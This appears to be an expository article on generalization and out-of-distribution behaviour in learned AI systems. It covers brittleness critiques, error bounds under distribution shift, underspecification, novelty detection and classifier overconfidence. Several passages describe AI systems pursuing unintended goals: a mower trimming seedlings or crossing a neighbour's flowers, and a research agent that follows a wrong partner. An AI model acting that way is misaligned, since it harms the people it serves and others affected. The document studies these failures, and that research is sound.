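# How learned AI systems behave in situations unlike their training

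## The claim that programs break outside their domain

Most AI systems in use today are learned systems, which means their designers train them on examples instead of writing out the desired behaviour line by line. The designers rely on the system to do something sensible in cases that resemble the examples, but eventually it will face a case they did not cover. A driverless car might reach a flooded underpass, or a program that processes refunds might have to handle a shop that changed its rules overnight. Much of a system's usefulness and danger depends on how it behaves in such cases. Researchers study this behaviour under several headings, including generalization, robustness and out-of-distribution behaviour.

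An old objection to computer programs is that they are brittle, meaning that they perform well in the narrow domain for which people built or trained them, but their performance collapses just outside it. The objection took its classic form in the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly in arguments about programs very different from today's, and only part of it applies to learned systems.

### Expert systems and common sense

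The claim was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's skill in one field. Their builders interview specialists and write down what they know as rules, each with a pattern and an action. The program stores facts about the case and checks whether a rule's pattern fits any of them. If it does, the program carries out the action with the details of the case filled in, which might mean adding a conclusion to the store, asking the user another question or printing a recommendation. If it doesn't, the program tries another rule. A medical rule might recommend a drug if the infection is in the blood, the organism is of a certain type and the patient isn't allergic to the drug. The program only applies such rules, so anything they leave out has no effect on its output.

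John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought such programs were impressive but lacked common sense. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses as its main example MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. When used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. It could represent bacteria, symptoms, laboratory tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not a doctor, a hospital, an illness or a death.

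In McCarthy's best example, MYCIN is told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy traced the error to two gaps. MYCIN's rules went straight from information about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient. And the formal methods of the time described an event by the new situation it produced, so they had no good way to represent two events happening at once, such as an antibiotic killing bacteria while the damaged gut loses fluid.

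By "brittle" McCarthy meant that these programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". The second problem matters more for safety, and MYCIN's record on it was mixed. When a user entered a bacterium that scientists had come to understand only after the program was finished, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" and stopped, which was harmless. But it stopped because the name wasn't in its vocabulary, and it made no estimate of whether its advice would be good. The cholera bacterium's name was in its vocabulary, so the program continued and made a fatal recommendation.

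McCarthy doubted that the builders could have solved the problem by adding more rules, because a rule holds a fact only as part of one procedure, which ties the fact to a single use. People use the same fact in many ways. For example, everybody knows that colliding objects often make a noise, and people use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise they have heard, or to predict that the dog will bark when an intruder steps on the gravel.

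McCarthy thought programs without common sense could still be useful. In the discussion printed after the section on *Common Sense Reasoning*, he gave MYCIN and chess programs as examples, and said that in MYCIN's case the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. An earlier draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), says more generally that until programs acquire some common sense, a human has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. So MYCIN's brittleness was tolerable largely because its advice went through a competent physician before reaching the patient.

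### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI research since 1965, thought programs had a deeper problem than missing facts. Even a program with all the facts would still have to find the few that matter in its current situation. According to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), it would have to classify the situation, search its store for facts that could bear on situations of that class, and then work out which of those facts bear on this particular one. Every added fact makes the search longer, and rules for guiding the search are more items to sort through. In people, however, the relevant point seems to come to mind more easily the more they know about a subject.

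Dreyfus borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Someone betting on a horse race reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother died yesterday, knows that this jockey takes such things hard, and for once bets against what past results suggest. A program with the same information would have both the mother's death and the news that the jockey's second cousin had become dogcatcher in another town. It would need to check the likely consequences of each fact before it could dismiss either.

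Dreyfus saw a circular problem behind the practical difficulty. Knowing which features of a situation matter requires knowing what kind of situation it is. That requires recalling relevant past situations, which can't be picked out without already knowing which features matter. AI researchers had hoped to avoid this with frames, which are stored descriptions of stereotyped situations such as a birthday party. Dreyfus replied in a later essay that a program would need a frame for recognizing which frame applied, then another frame for recognizing that one, and so on without end.

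Explicit rules quickly run into exceptions. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) illustrates this with a children's story from early research on language understanding. Janet plans to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although grammar suggests the one Jack owns. A programmer can add the rule that people do not want two of the same thing, but this is not true of marbles, cookies or dollar bills. Those exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

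*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) argues that people rely on know-how instead of rules. A child who plays with water for years learns to handle a great many typical cases without any theory of water. If this is right, it counts against explicit rules but leaves open what a machine might learn from a very large number of cases. Hubert Dreyfus conceded in 1992 that nobody had proved even the rule-based approach impossible. Today's language models handle the kite story easily, although nobody wrote them a rule about presents.

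### Lenat and Feigenbaum's two abilities

Some of the people who built expert systems agreed that these programs broke outside their domain, and hoped to fix the problem. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as what happens when a program meets problems its builders did not foresee. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff at the edge of its knowledge, an image that has stuck. In their account, people's competence has an edge too, but the plateau is much wider and the fall is gentler, because people can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge.

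This led them to the Breadth Hypothesis, the idea that acting intelligently in unexpected situations takes two abilities beyond specialist knowledge: falling back on increasingly general knowledge, and drawing analogies to specific knowledge from distant fields. Their example is an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit. She can fall back on general electronics, then on knowledge of electrical devices (switching it off and on again), then on knowledge of mechanical things (hitting it). She can also reason by analogy, looking for the electrical counterpart of a leaking pipe or remembering the last few times her car would not start.

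Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a narrow program for diagnosing skin diseases that concludes that an old car with reddish spots on its body has measles. In a second example, closer to the surprises that working systems encounter, someone in a factory accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see at once that the machine can still be used for large parts but not for small ones, which might fall through the hole, even if they had never considered the possibility before. A typical factory scheduling program can't work out any consequences of the hole, because it describes the machine at one fixed level of detail.

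Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for this claim strong but ranked it below the evidence for their other main principle, that specialist performance rests on specialist knowledge. The evidence came from the failures of narrow programs, and no broad program yet existed to show that breadth would prevent those failures. They also had no worked-out answer to Dreyfus's objection about relevance. They planned to wait until programs were finding distant analogies by slow, exhaustive search, then study what knowledge lets people skip most of that search, and write that down too.

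Their remedy was to enter common knowledge by hand, in a project called Cyc. They guessed that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishful alternatives, but AI systems got their breadth mostly that way, from very large networks trained on enormous amounts of text. The diagnosis has held up better than the remedy. It implies, testably, that the performance of a system with wide general knowledge and some facility for analogy should fall less steeply outside its domain than MYCIN's did. But the diagnosis concerns only competence, and both abilities would serve an unwanted goal as well as a wanted one.

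### From "it will break" to "it can do no harm"

The breakdown claim is that programs will not work outside their domain. McCarthy, Dreyfus, and Lenat and Feigenbaum all argued for some version of it. People often conflate it with the harmlessness inference, which adds that a system that breaks so easily cannot do much damage.

The inference appears mostly in journalism, often as a joke. Fortune (2018) reported that Justine Cassell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, advised anyone who fears an android revolution to "just stand in a puddle. The robot will electrocute itself." She was speaking at a dinner at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* suggests escaping a crazed two-legged robot by going into a room and shutting the door. A Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020),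 makes the related, more serious argument that doomsday scenarios are "nowhere in sight" because AI is still far from true intelligence. That argument rests on AI's general incapacity, of which brittleness is only one part.

Many people find this thought natural, though it was a casual remark. The reasoning holds only if a system that leaves its domain stops, or acts without effect, before it has done anything serious. That is sometimes true, as when a program halts with an error message on unfamiliar input, which is about the best way it could fail.

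The cholera case shows that a program can fail outside its domain without crashing. MYCIN produced a well-formed recommendation of the same kind it gave when it was right, and a doctor who followed it and did nothing else would probably have lost the patient. MYCIN did break down, as the claim says programs do, but the failure would have been harmful without a doctor to catch it. Similarly, a puddle protects people from a robot only if the resulting failure shuts off the motors. Whether brittleness protects anybody therefore depends on what a system does in an unfamiliar situation and what it is connected to at the time.

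### Learned systems and four responses to novelty

Designers train a learned system instead of writing rules for it. They set up a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They then give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths until the outputs are right. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that the designer supplies a history of inputs paired with outputs and hopes the network will extrapolate appropriately to other inputs. In a variant called reinforcement learning, the system learns from a score of how well each action turned out, rather than from correct answers.

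An engineer could read the rules of a program like MYCIN and see what they left out. A trained network consists of numbers, and its limits are not written down anywhere. A rule-based program does nothing when no rule fits, whereas a plain network turns any input of the right format into some output, however strange the input. It won't give a message like "unrecognized response" unless its designers build that in or train for it.

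Dreyfus similarly complained that networks could not recognize situations in which what they had learned was inappropriate, so a person had to notice the failure and supply new examples. He thought the worst case was a structural change in the world, like the 1973 oil crisis, when even the trainer may no longer know the right answers. Reinforcement learning looked more promising to him, because new conditions change the score and so push the system to adapt, but it still needed a good way to handle situations that had never come up in training. He was judging the networks of 1992, and how far his judgement holds for later ones is an empirical question.

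Dreyfus and Dreyfus also pointed out a subtler problem. A network has to extend what it learned to new cases "of the same type", and the designer has a particular type in mind. When the network does something unexpected, one could say that it failed to generalize, or equally that it had been following a different definition of the type all along and the difference only now became visible. Dreyfus's 1992 book illustrates this with a story about an army project to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did well until it was tested on new photographs, and somebody then realized that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. Dreyfus gives no source for the story, so it can't be counted as evidence.

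The training distribution is the range of situations that a system's training examples came from, including how often each occurs. An input or situation is out-of-distribution if the training distribution did not cover it or made it very rare. A situation is novel if it violates an assumption the system relies on, so the same situation can be novel for one system and routine for another. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of novelty.

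Take a robot lawnmower that learned its job in gardens where everything low and green was grass. A plastic flamingo on the lawn may be out-of-distribution, but if the mower steers around it like any other obstacle, no assumption has failed. Now the owner digs a bed right across the middle of the lawn and sows vegetables in it. A few weeks later the bed is full of low green seedlings. That is novelty for this mower, though not for one that trained among vegetable beds. It could respond in four ways:

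- It could fail safe, which means noticing that something is wrong and stopping, abstaining or asking for help without causing harm. The mower halts at the edge of the bed and sends the owner a message.
- It could fail while acting, which means carrying on although its behaviour no longer works. The mower drives into the soft soil, its wheels spin, and it digs ruts until the battery runs down.
- It could improvise, which means finding a new way to the assigned goal. The bed has cut off the far half of the lawn, so the mower goes round by the garden path. Or it goes through a gap in the hedge and across the neighbour's flowers, which also gets the grass cut. Improvising covers both, whether or not the users would have allowed the route.
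- It could show goal misgeneralization, which means keeping its skills in the new situation while using them for a goal the designers did not intend. The mower crosses the bed without trouble and trims the seedlings to an even height. In training, "cut whatever is low and green" had earned exactly the same score as "cut the grass".

Stopping does not count as failing safe if the stop itself does harm, as it might if the mower halted across a busy pavement. Failing while acting is also easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization, because the owner loses the vegetables either way. The mower loses its skill when it fails while acting, but keeps it in goal misgeneralization. Better wheels and steering would therefore reduce the ruts caused by the first failure, but a mower with the wrong goal would still cut the seedlings just as short.

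## What theory says about behaviour outside the training data

Engineers usually judge a learned system by its score on examples set aside before training. A high score is good evidence about further cases from the same source, but by itself it guarantees nothing about cases from elsewhere. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that most machine-learning research assumes that training and test examples come from one fixed distribution. Given that assumption and enough examples, theorems guarantee that a rule's error rate on the training data is close to its error rate on new data, but this guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes.

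### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a courier trains a program to decide whether a parcel goes by bicycle or by van. All the training parcels come from a bookshop whose heavy parcels are also its long ones. The program could learn to send anything over 5 kg by van, or anything longer than 50 cm.

| Parcel | Weight | Length | Right answer | Weight rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
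| Training 1 | 1 kg | 20 cm | bicycle | bicycle | bicycle |
| Training 2 | 2 kg | 30 cm | bicycle | bicycle | bicycle |
| Training 3 | 8 kg | 70 cm | van | van | van |
| Training 4 | 9 kg | 90 cm | van | van | van |
| New: fishing rod | 1 kg | 150 cm | van | bicycle | van |

Both rules give the right answer for every training parcel. They would also do so for ten thousand held-out parcels of the same kind, so a bigger test from the same shop would not show which rule the program had learned. The difference matters only once a fishing shop becomes a customer.

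A change in how often each kind of parcel appears can cause the same failure, even if no kind is new. If one bookshop parcel in a thousand had been a long, light poster tube, the weight rule would have been 99.9% accurate. If half of the fishing shop's parcels are long and light, the rule's error rate rises from 0.1% to 50%.

### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues asked what theory can still guarantee when the distribution changes. They call the training conditions the source domain and the new conditions the target domain. One of their examples is a spam filter that engineers train on existing users' email and then give to a new user, who gets different mail. For problems with two possible answers, they proved that every rule in the class a system can learn from satisfies this inequality:

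target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

- Target error is the share of cases in the new conditions that the rule gets wrong, which is what the engineers want to know.
- Source error is the same share in the training conditions.
- Divergence measures how differently the learnable rules can behave in the two domains. Take any two of them and work out how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces.
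- λ (lambda) is the combined error, source plus target, of the single learnable rule that does best on both domains together. If λ is large, no learnable rule suits both domains, and training on the source can't be expected to help much.

The version for practical use estimates the divergence from samples and adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof starts from the fact that whenever the learned rule is wrong about a target case, either the best joint rule is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The learned rule's target error is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of the best joint rule's errors on the two domains.

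In the parcel example, suppose the program can learn only the weight rule or the length rule. The two rules agree on all of the bookshop's parcels and disagree on half of the fishing shop's, so half the divergence is 0.5. The length rule is right everywhere, so λ is zero. The bound therefore limits the target error to 50%, whichever rule the program has learned. The actual target error is 50% for the weight rule and zero for the length rule.

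Real applications are usually worse, partly because nobody can calculate λ without labelled examples from the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt an old classifier. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of one type of product and testing them on clothing reviews. They treated λ as negligible and estimated the divergence by training another classifier to tell reviews of the two products apart. The estimate was useful for ranking the sources, since those further from clothing gave higher error. But they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

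The divergence is also a worst case over every pair of learnable rules, including pairs that no training run would produce. Suppose the courier's program can read the sender's logo. Then some pair of learnable rules may agree about every bookshop parcel and disagree about every fishing-shop parcel. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound only limits the error to 100%, which no error rate can exceed anyway. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, conclude that bounds of this type are usually vacuous in real settings for this reason. The bound is still a standard starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers the theory of deep learning, introduces the subject with it and gives the same warning about domains that are easy to tell apart. The system may still do well when the bound is vacuous,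 but the theorem can't show it.

Rosenfeld and Garg's own bound replaces the worst pair with a more plausible comparison. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the trained critic still rarely disagrees with the original on target inputs, the original's error there is probably low. Their bound held in nearly all their tests on image data, including some where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Mishra and Liu (2025) tightened the bound in *ODD* by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs.

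Both methods need a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, so they suit a hospital about to install a new scanner better than a moving car that meets something unfamiliar. They also assume that the critic's answers differ from the classifier's at least as much as the true answers do. Rosenfeld and Garg note that nobody can bound error under distribution shift without some assumption of this kind.

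### Equally accurate models that diverge

The parcel example would matter less in practice if real training procedures reliably preferred one of the two rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) checked whether they do. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

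The simplest case in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of versions whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the version that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

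They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial connection strengths. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

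All 50 networks scored lower on the distorted images, which is brittleness in the old sense, but their scores also spread further apart, which is the sign of underspecification. A network's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on distorted ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would have been more or less a random choice. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the networks typically gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ordinary test images of the same kinds of object.

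Scale improved average accuracy more than it reduced the spread in accuracy. Larger networks first trained on a much bigger image collection reached 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. But the standard deviation of their accuracy on images with reduced contrast was still about twenty times that on ordinary images. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems, but the argument applies to any procedure that selects models only by their score on familiar data.

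The same thing happened with a system intended for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared two versions' predicted probabilities with how often the disease was present. The two were about equally well calibrated on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

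Models can also fail in new conditions for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was informative in the training data, so the most accurate rule had to use it. Engineers would have needed different data rather than another training run with a new seed. When the problem is underspecification, the training procedure may well produce some models that behave properly, and engineers can look for them with stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour directly.

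Stress testing is difficult because someone has to think of the right test beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues proved that, for a simple type of network, a small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error while hardly affecting another that was equally accurate in training. A test that exposes one network's weakness may therefore miss another's.

### Novelty relative to an agent and a task

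All of this assumes that the new conditions differ from the old ones in a way that matters. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) tries to define when they do. In its framework, novelty depends on the agent, its task and its history of experience.

Somebody first has to supply two measures for the task. Dissimilarity is a number for how much two situations differ for the purposes of the task. Regret is how much worse the agent's action turns out than the best action would have. Boult and colleagues then separate three kinds of novelty:

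- World novelty is a state of the world whose dissimilarity from everything in the agent's experience exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Observation novelty is the same thing measured on what the agent's sensors deliver, which is only part of the world.
- Agent novelty occurs when the agent can't match its observation to any internal state it has, or matches it to a state reserved for unfamiliar inputs.

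Novelty in the world, in the sensor data and in the software's response don't always occur together. If a robot lawnmower reaches a bed of seedlings and its camera is so coarse that seedlings and grass produce the same image, the novelty is imperceptible, and better software could not find it in the image. If the images differ but the software classes the seedlings as grass, the novelty is ignored. A smear on the lens could produce faux novelty by making a familiar lawn look different. To recognize the bed as unfamiliar and stop, the mower therefore needs both a sensor that registers the difference and software that responds to it.

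Boult and colleagues tested their definitions on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent chose each push by simulating what would happen next, using fixed values for quantities such as gravity and the pole's length. Changing either within reasonable limits made the agent's assumptions false, but to the researchers' surprise, it balanced the pole as well as before. It did worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart, because that force changes which push is correct, whereas different gravity mostly does not.

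Boult and colleagues use the term "managed novelty" for a change that does little harm to a system's performance. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do, and a system can keep working even when its model of the world is wrong.

The framework defines novelty but does not provide a way to detect it. The same event can count as novel or familiar, depending on the dissimilarity measure and threshold chosen. In general, the agent cannot establish world novelty itself, because that would require full access to the world and to the agent's own history.

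### When a system can learn to detect novelty

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. After training, the system receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and has to classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. Detection counts as learnable if there is some algorithm that, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its class of rules allows, given enough familiar examples.

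If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule for detecting the unfamiliar ones. This holds for any class of rules that can flag some inputs and accept others, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a courier's program is trained only on a bookshop's parcels and must flag parcels from unfamiliar kinds of customer. If both send some 5 kg parcels, whether the program should flag one depends on how many the unfamiliar customers send, and the training data contain nothing about those customers. The algorithm will produce the same detector however many they send, though the best answer differs.

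Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, they can lie arbitrarily close together. However many examples the engineers collect, infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs will fit them all. Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still not learnable in this case for many ordinary classes of rules.

Detection becomes learnable, with a suitable class of rules, if there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as there is between handwritten digits and photographs of places. Detection may not be learnable for two sets of photographs with similar subjects, but Fang and colleagues left that question open. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches the same conclusion for a second common measure,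 how reliably a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the algorithm may use any rule and any number of examples. They also relaxed the requirement that a number of examples fixed in advance be enough for every case. Detection then becomes learnable when there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or when the two do not overlap and one of the distributions is sufficiently smooth.

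They suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible, but any guarantee for a detector then depends on an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, which designers often know very little about.

### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

So far, an error has meant any wrong answer, which does not distinguish failing while acting from goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does. It uses two notions that can be checked from outside the system, and does not require the system to have desires or any internal representation of a goal.

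A system is capable of a task in some setting if engineers can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a new one from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

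Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its task is to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it is accompanied by a partner that knows the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability. When they left its view alone and replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another. Training had rewarded only the correct order, but following the partner had always produced that order. The agent's competence made the result worse, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

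The capability requirement excludes some cases that an earlier definition would include. That definition, from the researchers who trained a well-known coin-collecting agent, required only that an agent act in a goal-directed way without earning high reward. An agent that pursues the wrong goal because it can no longer achieve the right one would fit that definition, but Shah and colleagues class this as a failure of capability.

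Engineers could, in principle, also test this definition by giving the lawnmower a little extra training on lawns with vegetable beds. If it soon cuts the grass and leaves the seedlings alone, it already had the necessary skill but was using it for the wrong goal. If it still gets stuck in the soft soil, it lacked competence.

Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and "quickly" has no fixed meaning. There is also a risk of attributing goals to any behaviour, since one could describe the stuck agent as very good at pursuing the goal of staying put. For their own examples, they therefore required that the system score close to the maximum on a non-trivial task. Deciding which tasks are non-trivial takes judgement, so some cases will be borderline.

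### What the theory leaves undecided

None of these results predicts how a particular system will respond to a given surprise. Shah and colleagues say that when two models would both do well in training, which one results depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to settle on some rules rather than others. Nobody has a theory of those biases precise enough to predict whether a given mower will stop at the vegetable bed, get stuck in it, go round it or trim it.

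Even if the error bounds were tight, they would not settle how a system behaves outside its training data, because they count wrong answers without regard to their consequences. An error rate of 10% could mean that one parcel in ten goes by van unnecessarily, or that one in ten falls off a bicycle into traffic. The results on detection have a similar gap, since they don't establish what a system does after it correctly flags an input as unfamiliar, which could be to stop or to do something else.

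## Experiments on noticing the unfamiliar and stopping or asking

A system can fail safely only if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar. For a robot lawnmower at the edge of a vegetable bed, the signal could be a drop in its confidence that it is looking at grass. Image classifiers usually produce a confidence with each answer, so the simplest safeguard is to stop or call a person whenever the confidence is low. This works only if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. In experiments it usually does, but often not by enough, and there is a proof that it can also rise.

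### How a classifier becomes confident

A classifier first computes a score for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into confidences, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose the mower's classifier gives grass a score of 2, path 1 and flower 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives confidences of 67%, 24% and 9%. The three confidences always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any to "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between the scores. If all three scores were five times as large (10, 5 and 0), the confidence in grass would be 99.3%.

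In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that these gaps between class scores can grow without limit. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, each class score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns of active units, and each applies in one region of the input space.

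Multiplying all of an input's numbers by an ever larger factor eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps widening and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every input, unless two classes have identical weights in that region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence.

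The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the same construction on four ordinary image classifiers. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Many valid but meaningless images can therefore produce very high confidence, although these ones were deliberately constructed. An older type of network, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, doesn't have this problem, because its confidences become nearly equal across classes far from the data.

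### The drift toward a cautious guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions tended to move toward a constant. They call this constant the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would give the lowest average error in training if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. They saw this pattern across eight datasets of images and text, including skin images from patients in another country and sketches shown to a network trained on photographs.

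Kang and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. Training tunes each layer's weights to patterns in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and in a trained network these constants together produce something close to the optimal constant solution.

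They also found exceptions. Images altered to fool the network produced stronger signals than ordinary images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces when the researchers added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

The two results are compatible. Hein and colleagues' proof covers inputs whose numbers grow without limit, so the signal must grow too. The drift occurs when an input of ordinary size matches the learned patterns poorly. If a strange input matches one pattern strongly, as the speckled faces perhaps did, the network can still give a confident answer.

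Hein and colleagues measured one case in which the drift was only partial. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence in its top answer was 95% on familiar photographs, 80% on photographs of house numbers and about 83% on smoothed random noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but a complete drift would have taken it to 10%.

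A cautious prediction also doesn't guarantee a cautious action. Kang and colleagues set a task in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining earns 0, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 80%. They compared two designs:

- One network predicts the points that each option would earn, and the system picks the best option. Its constant guess is −3.5 for each of the ten classes (right one time in ten) and 0 for declining. As the images got noisier, its predictions drifted toward these values and it declined more often.
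- The other is a standard classifier that always picks the most probable class. It almost never declined, however uncertain it was.

The two earned similar scores on familiar images, but the first outscored the second by a growing margin as the images became stranger. The drift is therefore useful only if the designers have made the default output safe. A network that predicts a car's steering angle might drift toward the average angle, which is roughly straight ahead and doesn't help on a bend.

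### A detector with a threshold

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs flags any image for which the classifier's top confidence is below a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers run the classifier on familiar images that they kept out of training and record its top confidence on each. They decide what share of these images they can tolerate flagging by mistake, usually 5%, and choose the threshold so that this share falls below it.

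Suppose a system's confidence is below 60% on exactly 50 of 1,000 familiar images. Setting the threshold at 60% then flags 5% of the familiar images. The system flags a new image at 55% and accepts one at 80%. The 5% setting is a convention in the field, and *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such detectors, reports how many unfamiliar inputs they accept at that setting.

With the CIFAR-10 network, the detector missed 78.3% of the house numbers. Given 1,000 familiar photographs and 1,000 house numbers, it would raise 50 false alarms and catch 217 house numbers. In practice, unfamiliar inputs are usually much rarer. If they make up one image in a hundred, 10,000 images would produce about 495 false alarms and 22 correct ones. Someone who has to respond to these alarms may well stop taking them seriously.

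The same detector looks better on another common measure, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Here it was 85%. A reader who saw only that number could easily think the detector was nearly ready for use.

Hein and colleagues improved the detector by training the network on noise images as well. They adjusted each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes. Misses on house numbers fell to 11.8%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar photographs. But on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, misses fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

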